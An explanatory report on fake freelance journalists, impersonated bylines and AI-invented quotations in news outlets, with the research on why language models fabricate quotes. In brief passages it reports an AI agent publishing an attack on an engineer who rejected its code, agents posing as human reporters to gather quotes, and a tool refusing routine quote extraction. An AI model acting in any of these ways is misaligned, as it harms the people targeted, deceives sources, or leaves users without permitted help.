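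Furedi took his suspicions to Press Gazette, and Tobitt began contacting the publications. Business Insider removed both essays within two and a half hours of her enquiry on 19 August, and Cone removed its article the same day. Index on Censorship began taking its article down and has since said that AI wrote it. Naked Politics, a British site for young readers, kept its article up while it investigated, then withdrew it because of "likely false or unverifiable information". SFGate did the same after Tobitt's story came out. Business Insider's wider removal of first-person essays began with Blanchard's two.

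By then, another editor, Herrera, had nearly published Blanchard. In early August, she pitched his newsletter for freelancers a survival guide to the first 90 days of freelancing. He was delighted by how specific the pitch was and commissioned the piece. The draft made him uneasy, and he asked other editors for advice on LinkedIn before her demands for payment convinced him not to publish it. Wired had withdrawn the wedding story more than two months earlier, but its note to readers cited only editorial standards, so an editor who found the note would not have learned that the writer had invented people.

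### The Grind's food issue

The experience of The Grind, a free Toronto magazine about local politics and culture, suggests that pitches like Blanchard's come from more than one unusually persistent person. In spring 2025 its volunteer editors, Fernando Arce and Saima Desai, asked for pitches for a special issue on food. They received more than 50 and accepted about 24, including some from writers who had an interesting angle but no portfolio.

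According to The Grind's *Catching Junk AI Stories*, the editors' first doubts were about an article on family tensions in two immigrant-run restaurants in Toronto's suburbs. It quoted the owners, described the scent of turmeric and cardamom, and mentioned a stained notebook by the counter. The writer did not live in Canada and, on a call, claimed to be an "expert researcher" who had also described places in China without visiting them. The editors could not find the restaurants, and the writer eventually admitted by email that the people and places were "fictional composites".

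The editors then checked every draft and strongly suspected that AI had written seven of them. They relied partly on style, which is weak evidence, but they also asked the writers for their sources' contact details. Some writers stopped replying. Two sent phone numbers beginning with 555, the prefix American films use for fictional numbers.

Others went to more trouble. One supplied a website for a labour organiser's workplace, but the man who answered the phone number listed there had never heard of the organisation. Another gave the editors an expert's email address, and someone replied from it to arrange a video call but never turned up. A reply from an address the writer supplied proves very little, because a writer who invents a source can also answer the source's email.

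The Grind postponed the issue by a week, to 20 June, and asked writers it trusted for replacements. In J-Source's *Toronto indie mag pushes back against ‘AI-generated slop’*, Desai says she had to start assuming bad faith when she read drafts, which she found horrible. If the editors were right about all seven, more than a quarter of the pieces they had accepted were fakes. This suggests that fakes can be very common when editors invite strangers to write short pieces on a stated theme, though one small magazine's open call is little evidence about commissioned journalism in general.

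### More pitches, and more alike

The Grind's editors wrote in *Reality Bites* that they had never had to deal with AI pitches before that issue, and Arce told J-Source that the problem had been growing for four to six months. By August 2025, the section editor at a British tabloid had described "a blizzard" of AI pitches to City AM. But the editor of The Mill, a Manchester newsletter, wrote in *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* that he did not think he had received any, and invited readers to try to fool him.

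The pitches reported in 2026 are more uniform. On 21 January, three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received almost identical pitches within three minutes of one another. Each was about 140 words long and offered a British Columbia story with no specific details. Krichel, who works there, asked two of the senders for their portfolios, and both sent a link to the same website. One agreed to a video call and told her that he lived in Nigeria, had no plans to interview anyone and did not use AI for his pitches.

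In October, Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine Undark, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that editors' inboxes were "absolutely inundated". A year earlier, Undark had begun requiring freelancers to tick a box confirming they had read its ban on AI text, which also covers pitches. He says it has made no difference. One elaborate pitch was about a 1966 scheme that drafted men with low test scores into the Vietnam War. After much insistence, the editors got its author on the phone. She was a young woman, perhaps even a child, who said she was in Pakistan, and she did not know the material in her pitch.

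Hanna Raskin of The Food Section asks on her pitch form whether the writer used AI to develop or word the idea, and says that a yes is not necessarily disqualifying. Herrera reports that writers have answered yes on 31 submissions, and that Raskin suspects the true number is far higher. In *Why one food editor is making writers pick up the phone*, Raskin calls the flood of pitches "unmanageable". She has since decided to take pitches by phone.

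Nearly all of this evidence comes from editors' impressions of their own inboxes. They may miss the best AI pitches, and they may mistake a person's dull writing for a chatbot's. The anonymous editor who dealt with Blanchard told Tobitt how hard it can be to tell an AI pitch from a mediocre human one that might still have potential. But editors in several countries mostly report the same trend, so the increase in AI pitches is almost certainly real, though nobody can reliably say how large it is.

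### What is easiest to fake

Furedi told Tobitt that Blanchard could get away with an opinion piece, a mental health essay for Business Insider, or perhaps a Wired article about life online. But he said "you can't fake" reporting that involves going to a place and talking to people.

He is right about the essays, because a personal essay may have only one witness, the person who wants to be paid. When Business Insider searched its archive, it found problems with first-person essays but none with its news articles or videos, according to the memo that Tobitt quotes. Some of the supposed authors contradicted themselves about their own families. Roush (2025), in *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays*, quotes a Daily Beast review which found that "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son, and four months later had "sons". An editor could catch this only by comparing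 two essays, which would be impossible if the writer had published just one.

The man who pitched the chicken shop story also placed a personal essay on a website about vinyl records. It described listening to a damaged Led Zeppelin album with his father as a child. He told City AM that the essay was "pure fiction", and the site's owner has since removed it.

Stories about internet culture are also easy to fake, because the events happen online and editors don't expect the writer to have travelled or met anyone. People in online communities also often use pseudonyms. Still, a simple search would have exposed the Wired story, because its characters were supposed to be well known online. A fake article about obscure people in a private chat group would be much harder to detect.

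Furedi's claim about places holds up less well. The Grind's editors had accepted the restaurant story and received a draft with smells, objects and quotations. The vinyl essay described a basement studio in Nashville that smelled of old electronics and cheap bourbon. SFGate published an article about visitors to a real theme park, and Index published one about Guatemala. Language models are trained on a great deal of travel and food writing, and sensory detail is relatively easy for them to imitate.

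A place gives an editor something to check. Gravemont was on no map, The Grind's restaurants had left no trace online, and the chicken shop pitch had its author sitting in a branch of Chicken Cottage in Stratford, where there isn't one. Using real places would have avoided these mistakes. Blanchard's Disneyland and Guatemala stories had real settings, so only the people had to be invented. When a writer sets a false story in a real town, as Goldiee apparently did in the Scottish Highlands, the editor has to find out whether anyone there gave an interview, which takes much longer.

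The editor of The Mill gives an example that supports a stronger version of Furedi's argument. His reporters' investigation of the University of Greater Manchester, which led to police searches and the vice-chancellor's suspension, depended on people meeting a reporter and deciding to trust her. A chatbot could not have uncovered the information in that article, even though it could have written something that looked similar.

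Recent attempts to automate the whole job mostly support him. By November 2026, at least four AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, had applied for a freelance job at the newsletter The Media Copilot. In *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, Pachal (2026) reports that he asked one agent, Ash, for a sample and found it potentially publishable after editing and a full fact-check. Another, Winnie, claimed that it could interview people, but it had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations and received one reply, from Pachal.

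The agents that applied to Pachal were open about being machines, which probably put people off. He also cites a Model Republic investigation that found a news site had used agents posing as human reporters to collect quotations from real experts. Those experts would have confirmed their quotations to a fact-checker who called.

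## False identities and past articles used as credentials

When a pitch suits their magazine, editors often search for the writer's name before replying. If they find articles in respectable publications, they are likely to assume that somebody there has already checked the writer, and to stop looking.

### How one acceptance leads to the next

As editor-in-chief of Policy Options, the online magazine of a Canadian think tank, the Institute for Research on Public Policy, Les Perreaux accepted an article from "Daniel Robson" in 2025 because Robson's byline had already appeared in other Canadian publications. Tobitt quotes him as later calling this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Perreaux also regretted that his decision might have led others to trust Robson's work.

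In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a very similar process. They showed that when people can see what others chose but not what those people knew, each may reasonably copy the earlier choices and ignore their own doubts. Later choices then add no new evidence, even though they appear to.

Suppose an editor who properly checks a stranger has an even chance of spotting a false identity. If six editors each make their own check, a false writer will get past all of them only once in 64 attempts. If the other five rely on the first editor's check, the writer will get past all six half the time. A seventh editor can't tell from the six bylines which of these happened. In practice, the first editor may not have checked at all.

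Editors can also trust a writer because they trust the intermediary who sends the work. A Florida weekly ran a column from a covert Iranian political influence campaign without checking the author, because the column came from a think tank that regularly sent the paper articles.

Robson also gave Perreaux reason to feel reassured by responding co-operatively to extensive feedback for almost a month. Such exchanges show only that somebody answers emails and accepts changes, though an editor may naturally feel they know a writer after a month of work on a draft. Blanchard was just as pleasant to edit at Wired, and a chatbot makes it easy to be this diligent.

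### Daniel Robson

Robson introduced himself to the Ottawa Citizen as a Canadian journalist specialising in extremism, terrorism and crime. The paper published him three times in its opinion section in 2025. Its editor-in-chief, Nicole Feriancek, recalled him as cordial, prompt and deferential by email. Canadian outlets, including the Montreal Gazette, the Western Standard, The Hub and Open Canada, published him more than two dozen times in all.

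The Citizen did not pay Robson for his opinion pieces, so it never received the kind of unusual payment request that made Wired doubt Blanchard.

His biography at Policy Options described him as an independent journalist who focused on community security and the legal and institutional side of public safety. It sounded expert but named no employer, university, book or city. Apart from an account on X, it included nothing an editor could check independently.

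Robson eventually pitched Türkiye Today, an English-language news site in Turkey, an investigation into a Canadian who supposedly ran a drug-trafficking and migrant-smuggling network through the country. Tobitt reports that the managing editor, Ilker Sezer, found that Robson's evidence did not stand up to closer inspection and that Robson would not speak on a video call. Sezer then noticed that Robson's photograph was probably AI-generated.

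An editor at Türkiye Today also asked Perreaux to vouch for Robson, and Perreaux realised that he couldn't. He was one of half a dozen editors who, judging by Robson's clips, should have been able to. In The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026), Perreaux recalled that his heart sank when he heard about the refused video call.

On 24 September 2026, Policy Options (2026) announced that it had removed the article because it could not resolve its concerns about the contributor's identity. Five days later, Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) reported that Robson had dealt with Canadian publications almost entirely by email. The other five outlets also removed his work. Bikhchandani and his colleagues had predicted that cascades would be fragile in this way, since a little new information can undo a consensus based on little information.

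The Citizen tried to verify Robson's identity after it learned of the concerns. He said he could communicate only by email because of recent emergency dental surgery, and couldn't meet in person because he was visiting family in France. He said he didn't know when he would be back in Canada because he might need another operation. When the editors told him openly that they wanted to confirm his identity in person, he said he was incensed by their questions, and he broke off contact.

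Any one of these excuses could be true, but together they let him avoid being seen or heard for as long as he liked. A real journalist with a sore jaw could have offered other proof of his identity, such as the name of a former colleague or a silent minute on camera.

Sezer also read Robson's articles together and found that they fiercely defended the Moroccan state and attacked its critics. Türkiye Today concluded that the persona's purpose seemed to be to target Moroccan dissidents. An editor in Ottawa or Montreal who saw one article about extremism would have had little reason to suspect this. Most editors look at clips to judge whether the writer is good. Reading ten in a row and asking who benefits would take perhaps an hour and might have exposed Robson much earlier.

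Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the name. Policy Options replaced his biography with a notice, *Daniel Robson* (2026), which says only that the magazine could not independently verify his identity. Perreaux saw signs of AI in the material Robson had sent, but he told The Canadian Press that a human was behind the deception and that AI was an "accelerant". He also allowed that the writer might be a real person who was "refusing to be who he really is".

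Publishing under an invented identity does not require AI, though AI makes producing two dozen articles much less work. PressProgress' *Post Millennial Journalist Was Created by a Computer* (2020) describes an article that the Post Millennial, a right-wing Canadian site, published in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. According to the Daily Beast, the article's author was one of at least 19 fake personas that had placed opinion columns in right-wing outlets as part of a Middle East propaganda campaign. The Post Millennial stood by its decision to publish.

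### The columnist in Mississippi

The Mississippi Free Press, a small nonprofit news site in Jackson, promises "deep, public-interest reporting", according to Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026). On 7 April 2026 it published an outside contributor's opinion column about the gig economy and local communities.

The site has an essay that appears to be this column, written as the testimony of a freelancer with Mississippi roots. The writer still chases payments, explains to their daughters why the family has to wait, and remembers learning on front porches and in fellowship halls about needing one another. In a personal column, details like these also work as credentials because they suggest that the writer belongs to the community, but they are very easy to make up.

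Kevin Edwards, who edits the opinion section, thought the column was unremarkable. He became suspicious when the author sent an invoice under a different name, and even then he doubted the author rather than the text. According to Tobitt, Edwards went back through his emails with the author and tried the social media links in the author's signature, all of which were dead or had never existed.

Edwards then searched for the writer's name together with a company listed on the writer's résumé. He found an editor who had had the same experience with the writer but recognized the deception before publishing anything. The writer's headshot also turned out to be AI-generated.

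A mismatched invoice is only a reason to ask questions, since honest freelancers use pen names, married names and company accounts. The dead links and the other editor's experience were much more damning, and Edwards could probably have found both before publication without special software, but he had no reason to look until the invoice arrived. His second search, which combined the writer's name with a former employer, is worth copying because it may bring up someone who has dealt with the writer. Searching the name alone may bring up only what the writer wants an editor to see.

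Edwards then pulled three columns he had planned to run because they showed similar signs. He said that other new authors who had recently sent him columns were also fake, and that all seemed to be writing from outside the country. Edwards wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that what a local opinion page publishes has more credibility than a social media post or an independent blog. A false writer who gets published there gains some of that credibility and can use it in the next pitch.

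### The impostor at Science

Robson's name helped as a credential only after Canadian outlets had published articles under it. An impersonator who takes an established journalist's name can use that journalist's past articles from the start. In 2026, someone posing as Caroline Williams, a British freelancer, wrote to the news section of Science and offered her real articles as clips. Science accepted a story about how the heartbeat affects the way the brain processes information, published it in June and paid £1,000.

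Science's editors have not identified any specific errors in the article, although they found that two of its quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. The impostor had also emailed the sources as Caroline Williams, so a fact-checker who wrote to them might well have heard that Williams had been in touch. Checking the article in this way could have made it seem unnecessary to check the author's identity separately.

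The deception was discovered because editors alerted the real Williams. Columbia Journalism Review reports that editors at several science magazines, including Brendan Maher of Nature, separately told her over the summer about suspicious emails in her name. She posted screenshots of the emails on LinkedIn with an all-caps warning. In mid-September, an editor at Science saw her posts and connected them to the article, three months after it was published.

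Tom Zeller Jr. admits that Undark, the magazine he runs, received a pitch from the impostor and rejected it only because the idea wasn't right. Nobody there had noticed anything suspicious. The false Williams contacted at least six publications within a few months, and the real Williams says the impostor has kept pitching.

John Travis, the managing news editor of Science, said, "We were conned." The AI detector Pangram later indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and first draft. Using AI may explain how one person could write to so many magazines, but the stolen name probably did more to win the commission.

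### Invented or stolen

An editor who searches for an invented writer will find only what the person behind the name has placed or posted. There may be a few recent articles and a photograph, but there will be no trace of colleagues, an old student newspaper or a conference programme. These gaps are hard to interpret, because a real beginner may have them too.

Impersonation of a real journalist is harder to suspect than an invented persona because a search brings up years of genuine work, which becomes more convincing the more carefully an editor reads it. But it is also much easier to disprove, since the editor can contact the real person. An email to the address on the journalist's own website, or a message to a long-established LinkedIn profile, will usually settle the matter within a day.

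The finance journalist Ruth Jackson-Kirby found articles under her name on FinanceBuzz, a personal finance site, that she had not written. The site also had an author page for her, with her work history and links to her website and LinkedIn profile, but the photograph was an AI-generated picture of somebody else. An editor could have reached her simply by following those links and asked whether she had written the articles.

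FinanceBuzz later showed her the email that had started it. It came from an address similar to hers, listed her career, linked to her articles and said she would love to contribute. She wrote that it looked much like the emails she regularly sends to editors. An editor who had never heard from her could have found out that the address was wrong only by comparing it with one from a source other than the email.

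### What happens to the person whose name it was

FinanceBuzz removed Jackson-Kirby's name from the articles and took down the author page. Until then, readers could have mistaken a stranger's articles about money for hers and trusted them because of her real career, which was displayed alongside them.

The damage to Williams is harder to trace. Science's notice makes clear to its readers that an impostor wrote the story, but it doesn't help her with editors who rejected a poor pitch sent in her name and thought less of her. She told Columbia Journalism Review that she has no idea how many editors now have her on a mental list of people to avoid.

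In a LinkedIn post that Tobitt quotes, Williams, an editor herself, said that a draft as clumsy as the impostor's hurts a freelancer's chances. She thought the editors at Science would understandably have rejected any later pitch from her. Freelancers rarely learn why an editor turned them down, so she could have kept losing work without finding out about the impostor.

Researchers have the same problem. Retraction Watch's *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’* describes a scientist named Shaaban, whose name an impostor used on a paper that was later retracted. He worries that the retraction will always be on his record and that people who want to attack him will mention it without checking why it happened. Journalism has no comparable central record of retractions, which may spare Williams that trouble but also leaves her no single place to correct the record.

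### Photographs, links and live conversations

Edwards and Sezer both concluded that a headshot was AI-generated, but only after other things had made them suspicious. Editors cannot count on noticing this at first glance. Michigan Public (2022) reported on a study by Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale in which people did no better than chance at telling generated faces from real ones, and rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy. Farid suspects that generated faces seem more trustworthy because the software favours average features, which look familiar. Image generators have improved a great deal since then.

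An editor can more usefully check whether the face in the headshot appears anywhere else. Someone who has worked as a journalist for ten years will often appear in other people's photographs, such as those from a panel discussion or an office party. If the name belongs to an established writer, the editor can compare the headshot with pictures on that writer's own site.

Days after Tobitt exposed Margaux Blanchard, an X account appeared in Blanchard's name. According to Press Gazette, its pictures appeared to be AI-generated and showed a very different woman from the one on the Gmail account that editors had seen. The mismatch may not have been a mistake by whoever ran the Gmail account, because anyone who had read about the scandal could have opened the X account.

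Links to past articles are easier to judge than a writer's face. The Tyee's *AI Scam Story Pitches Newsrooms* (2026) examined the portfolio behind some of the near-identical pitches that its editors received in January. Only three of the ten "published works" led to articles on media sites. Most of the others were Google Docs, four of them set to private. The contact number was ten zeros. One biography described the writer as a culture journalist exploring identity, and another as a humanist writer exploring science.

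Freelancers adjust their biographies for different markets, and old articles vanish when websites close. A private document is harder to excuse in a portfolio, which is meant for editors to read. An editor who only glanced at the list would have seen experience with ten publications. The Local found the same weakness in Goldiee's portfolio, where two links led to articles that PS had removed.

Avoiding a live video call is probably the most useful warning sign in these cases, because it is hard to fix with a better chatbot prompt. Robson refused video, Goldiee switched to a telephone call at the last minute, and the young writer who pitched Undark about the Vietnam War would agree only to a voice call. Some people have honest reasons to avoid a camera, including disability, a bad connection and fear for their safety, but most of them will accept another way of proving who they are.

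A live conversation shows only that a person exists. One of the men behind the pitches sent to The Tyee agreed to a video call, but he had no plans to interview anyone. An impersonator on camera could also fool an editor who has never seen the real journalist's face. The editor still has to confirm that the person on the screen is the journalist named on the clips, ideally through someone who has met the writer.

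Nicole Carpenter, who reports on the video game industry, came across a byline for another Nicole Carpenter, connected with a company called Modern Newsstand. The company was registered in Delaware but had no online presence. Carpenter already knew that she shared her name with an actor, an estate agent and a pest control expert, so a second journalist was possible. After searching for about a week, she still could not tell whether the other woman existed.

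## How invented quotations get into print

Verifying a writer's identity does not verify the quotations in the article. In 2026 several journalists whose identities nobody doubted published quotations that an AI tool had made up. They do not seem to have meant to deceive anyone, but a dishonest freelancer can exploit the same tendency of language models to invent quotations.

### Why a language model produces quotations

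Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a feature on the closure of rural law firms, with expert comment, but gives it no interviews. The model's training text includes a huge number of news features, and in most of them the reporter makes a claim, quotes someone with a relevant job commenting on it, and moves on. Once the model has produced a paragraph about closures, an opening quotation mark is therefore a likely next piece of text. The words likely to follow are those a lawyer would use about closures, in a slightly more conversational style. The model then closes the quotation and adds "says" and a name.

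A reporter who uses quotation marks is telling readers that a particular person said those exact words. A language model produces quotation marks the way it produces commas, by calculating that they are likely to come next. It works without notes or a recording, and can produce a quotation even if no interview took place.

A model can still reproduce a real quotation if the line appeared so often in its training text that the model has in effect memorised it, or if the user or a search tool supplies a source to copy from. Most of what a law professor has told reporters is not famous enough to be memorised, and a writer who has done no interviews has no source to supply.

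In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models could match thousands of real quotations to their authors without being given any sources. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, two of the strongest models in the test, were right only 21% to 27% of the time, and several others were right less than 10% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. This task is the reverse of asking a model for a quotation, and the models' reasoning modes were off or at their lowest setting. Still, a model that usually can't match a real quotation to its author is unlikely to have reliably memorized that author's words.

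The model can reproduce the general views of many public figures well. A professor's articles, lectures and earlier interviews make some opinions much more probable after her name than others. An invented quotation therefore tends to express her known position in words common in her field. If the model's training data includes little text about a person, the quotation can instead resemble what people in that job usually say.

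### Why editors believe them

An editor who doesn't contact anyone about a quotation can judge only whether it sounds like something the person would say. Joshua King, who published Goldiee's article about Scottish law firms, told The Local that its false quotations didn't make him suspicious because they were "what I would have expected those quoted to have said". Elaine Sutherland, the professor in that article, had never said the words attributed to her but recognised them as her real beliefs. Sally Augustin, one of the design experts in the Dwell article, could not remember an interview but said her quotation "sounds exactly like something that I would say".

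An editor can't be expected to reject a quotation as out of character when the supposed speaker finds it in character. Checking whether a quotation sounds right used to be more useful, because a person inventing a lawyer's remark had to know some law or risk an obvious mistake. It is much less useful against a model trained on a great deal of legal writing. If nine in ten genuine quotations and nine in ten invented ones sound right to an editor, then sounding right doesn't change the odds that a quotation is genuine.

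Being more suspicious does not solve the problem either. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models judged whether single news passages were fabricated, without being able to look anything up. They flagged 92% to 100% of the fabricated articles, but also 20% to 68% of the genuine passages (46% overall). The events were too recent to be in the models' training text, so real and invented news looked alike.

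A reader with that record who checked 1,000 passages, ten of them fabricated, would catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 455 genuine passages as fabricated. An experienced editor may well do better than these models, but has the same difficulty with a new quotation from a real person, because the words contain no information about whether anyone said them.

### How often AI assistants get quotations wrong

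The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of the 2,709 answers they rated, 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sourcing, and 20% had significant inaccuracies.

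The journalists also checked direct quotations against the sources that the assistants cited. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or the speaker. Gemini did worst, at 20%, and Copilot did best, at 4%, though it also quoted people least often. These assistants could search the web, so access to a source does not guarantee that a model will quote it accurately.

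A companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into four kinds:

| Error | Question | What the assistant did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented quotation | Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as Putin's "bridgehead" in the EU, which was not in the source it cited |
| Altered quotation | Is Trump starting a trade war? | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war", when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
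| Wrong speaker | What is the Ukraine minerals deal? | ChatGPT gave Volodymyr Zelensky a remark by his economy minister, whom the source had named correctly |
| No quotation marks | Why does Zelensky not wear suits? | Perplexity did not separate a source's exact words from its own paraphrase |

Human journalists probably contributed to the Trudeau error. Several news outlets had reported, in their own words, that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. The Canadian journalist who rated the answer thought ChatGPT had taken the word from those reports.

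In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity seems to have invented two quotations, one attributed to the union and one to the city council. A third quotation was close to something the union's general secretary had said. She had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" "without any compensation". Both versions gave the correct figure of £8,000. Perplexity's version reads like a competent paraphrase placed in quotation marks, and it was listed under "Key Quotes".

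An earlier BBC test, with answers from December 2024, found that 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism. The EBU's figure is almost the same, but it counts answers rather than quotations. The BBC's own ratings allow a fairer comparison of the two rounds. They show that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the second round used free versions and most of the first did not.

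The EBU's results are now a year and a half old, and the companies have replaced the models. The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In a newer British test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and they were inconsistent about naming their sources. Current assistants may well do better than the EBU's 12%, but Full Fact did not score quotations separately, so its test provides no newer figure for comparison.

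In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested these tools in a way closer to how reporters use them. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM some or all of a set of 300 articles, court papers and studies about the proposed American ban on TikTok, then asked questions about the contents. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

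Several of the hallucinations included fabricated quotations, but more typically the tools made the subtler error of leaving out the speaker, which turned a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok into a statement of fact. The percentages are rough because one researcher rated only 40 answers on one subject. The experiment still shows that a tool can hallucinate even when a reporter has uploaded the right documents.

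### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A person asked for a quotation they don't have can say so, but the AI assistants in the EBU's test refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

The EBU report cites OpenAI researchers, who argue that the usual training and testing methods reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers who train models to do well on the first kind of test will tend to get models that guess.

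### Ars Technica and The New York Times

The clearest account of an honest journalist's mistake comes from Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast. In February 2026 its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh. Edwards was ill and was adding material from Shambaugh's new blog post to an existing draft.

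In an explanation quoted by Tobitt, Edwards said he then tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to pull out exact passages from the post for his outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He put lines from those notes into the article as quotations without checking them against the blog.

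Ars Technica published the story on 13 February. Shambaugh noticed the problem at once, and Techdirt quotes him as writing that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". The site took the story down two days later and then fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

The decisive mistake was not checking the chatbot's quotations against the real post. Edwards had the post, which was public, and searching it for any of the quoted lines would have taken a few seconds. But a paraphrase in a reporter's notes looks just like a copied passage, particularly if the reporter had set out to collect exact quotations. Ars Technica now forbids its staff to use AI tools to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named person, even as a paraphrase.

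In April 2026, The New York Times published an invented quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition. According to the article, he had used a March speech to call members of parliament who had changed parties "turncoats" and say that they should resign that night and fight by-elections. More than two weeks later, the paper explained that an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the reporter had not checked.

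The corrected article quotes a speech from April, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to throw such members out. Both statements express the same anger, and a reader who follows Canadian politics could easily have believed the invented one. The tool's version roughly matched his attitude, but it had him telling a few politicians to resign rather than proposing a new power for voters. The mention of a March speech must have made the quotation look better sourced than it was, but it also gave the reporter a specific speech to check.

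### Summaries, missing files and books that don't exist

Peter Vandermeersch repeatedly made the same kind of mistake in a blog about journalism he was writing in 2026. He had previously edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and then run the newspaper group Mediahuis Ireland. Menno van den Bos, a journalist at NRC, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the blog's 53 posts (28%).

Vandermeersch told his readers that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise long reports, including an interview with the editor of The New York Times. He trusted the summaries to be accurate and quoted people from them. His mistake was to take quotations from summaries, which reword what people said, without checking them against the reports. He also admitted that some of the false quotations reflected his own interpretation of what people had said. The number of posts with false quotations may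 be lower than 15, because a quotation that can't be verified wasn't necessarily invented.

A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert comments from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article. A conventional program would probably have reported a missing file. The language model instead made up a typical-looking summary, including the experts. Berlingske had to remove seven paragraphs and correct two other quotations. The journalist apparently did not check the summary against the article, although it was in the newspaper's own archive.

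Another Danish newspaper, Politiken, had made a similar mistake a year earlier in a fact box about an author. The paper had an AI tool that built fact boxes from its archive, but somebody used an open chatbot instead, and nobody checked the result. The box contained false claims about the author's prizes and books.

AI often invents books, because a title and an author's name follow a simple pattern. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to produce it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Evidently neither Buscaglia nor King Features looked up the titles. The Sun-Times's own editors did not review the supplement containing the list, and the paper did not tell readers that another company had made it. Buscaglia, King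 Features or the newspaper could have found the problem with a few searches of a bookshop's website.

Newer models still invent publications when they rely on memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models supplied references to medical papers without searching the web. The share of answers that named a non-existent paper ranged from 10.2% for the best model to 98.4% for the worst. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. The models mostly invented new fakes instead of repeating existing ones, so a list of known false references would not help an editor much. A model with web search may do much better, but it still has to run the search and copy the result correctly.

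### Deliberate and careless fabrication

Goldiee told The Local that she had interviewed several people, but they had never heard of her. Edwards believed that he was quoting a real blog post. That difference should affect how an editor treats the writer and how far the editor trusts the writer's explanation. It is a poor guide to how many other articles are affected, since a careless habit can spoil as much work as a dishonest one. Ars Technica reviewed Edwards's recent articles and found no further problems, but van den Bos found doubtful quotations in more than a quarter of Vandermeersch's posts.

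A writer can also publish false quotations through carelessness and then knowingly leave them uncorrected, which is worse. Vandermeersch said he had realised late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, and that he should have corrected them then. He left them online.

Outsiders rarely know a writer's intentions, but they can see what happens when an editor asks for the source. A careless writer can usually point to a real document, where anyone can see the error. A writer who invented an interview has to explain why there is no recording, or blame an assistant, as Goldiee did.

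An invented quotation gives readers false information even if the writer used it in good faith. Readers rely on quotation marks to distinguish a person's words from a journalist's interpretation of them, and they can't tell from the page that a quotation is false. The writer's good faith also does little to help the person quoted. Shambaugh had already been the target of one AI system's article when another attributed to him words he hadn't written. Poilievre's opponents could have held him to a demand he never made. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* notes that readers expect much more exactness from a direct quotation than from a paraphrase, and that a false quotation can have legal consequences.

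Checking each quotation against its source catches both kinds of fabrication because the checker does not have to guess what the writer intended. If the words come from a document or a speech, the checker searches for them in the original. If they come from an interview, the checker asks for the recording or contacts the person at an address the writer did not supply. The first method would have exposed the errors at Ars Technica, The New York Times and Berlingske, and on Vandermeersch's blog. Hune-Brown used the second on Goldiee's articles. For a reading list, the checker looks up each book in a catalogue.

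The checker should ask the person whether the interview took place before showing them the quotation. Otherwise, someone in Augustin's position might approve a quotation because it sounds right, leaving the editor with a confirmed quotation from an interview that may never have happened. The comparison also has to cover paraphrases, since Hagar and colleagues found that AI tools often fail to attribute opinions correctly.

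Even this would miss some fabrications. If a marketing company invents an expert and emails a comment to a reporter, the printed words will match the email, so the reporter also has to find out whether the expert exists.

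## Who runs false bylines and experts, and what they gain

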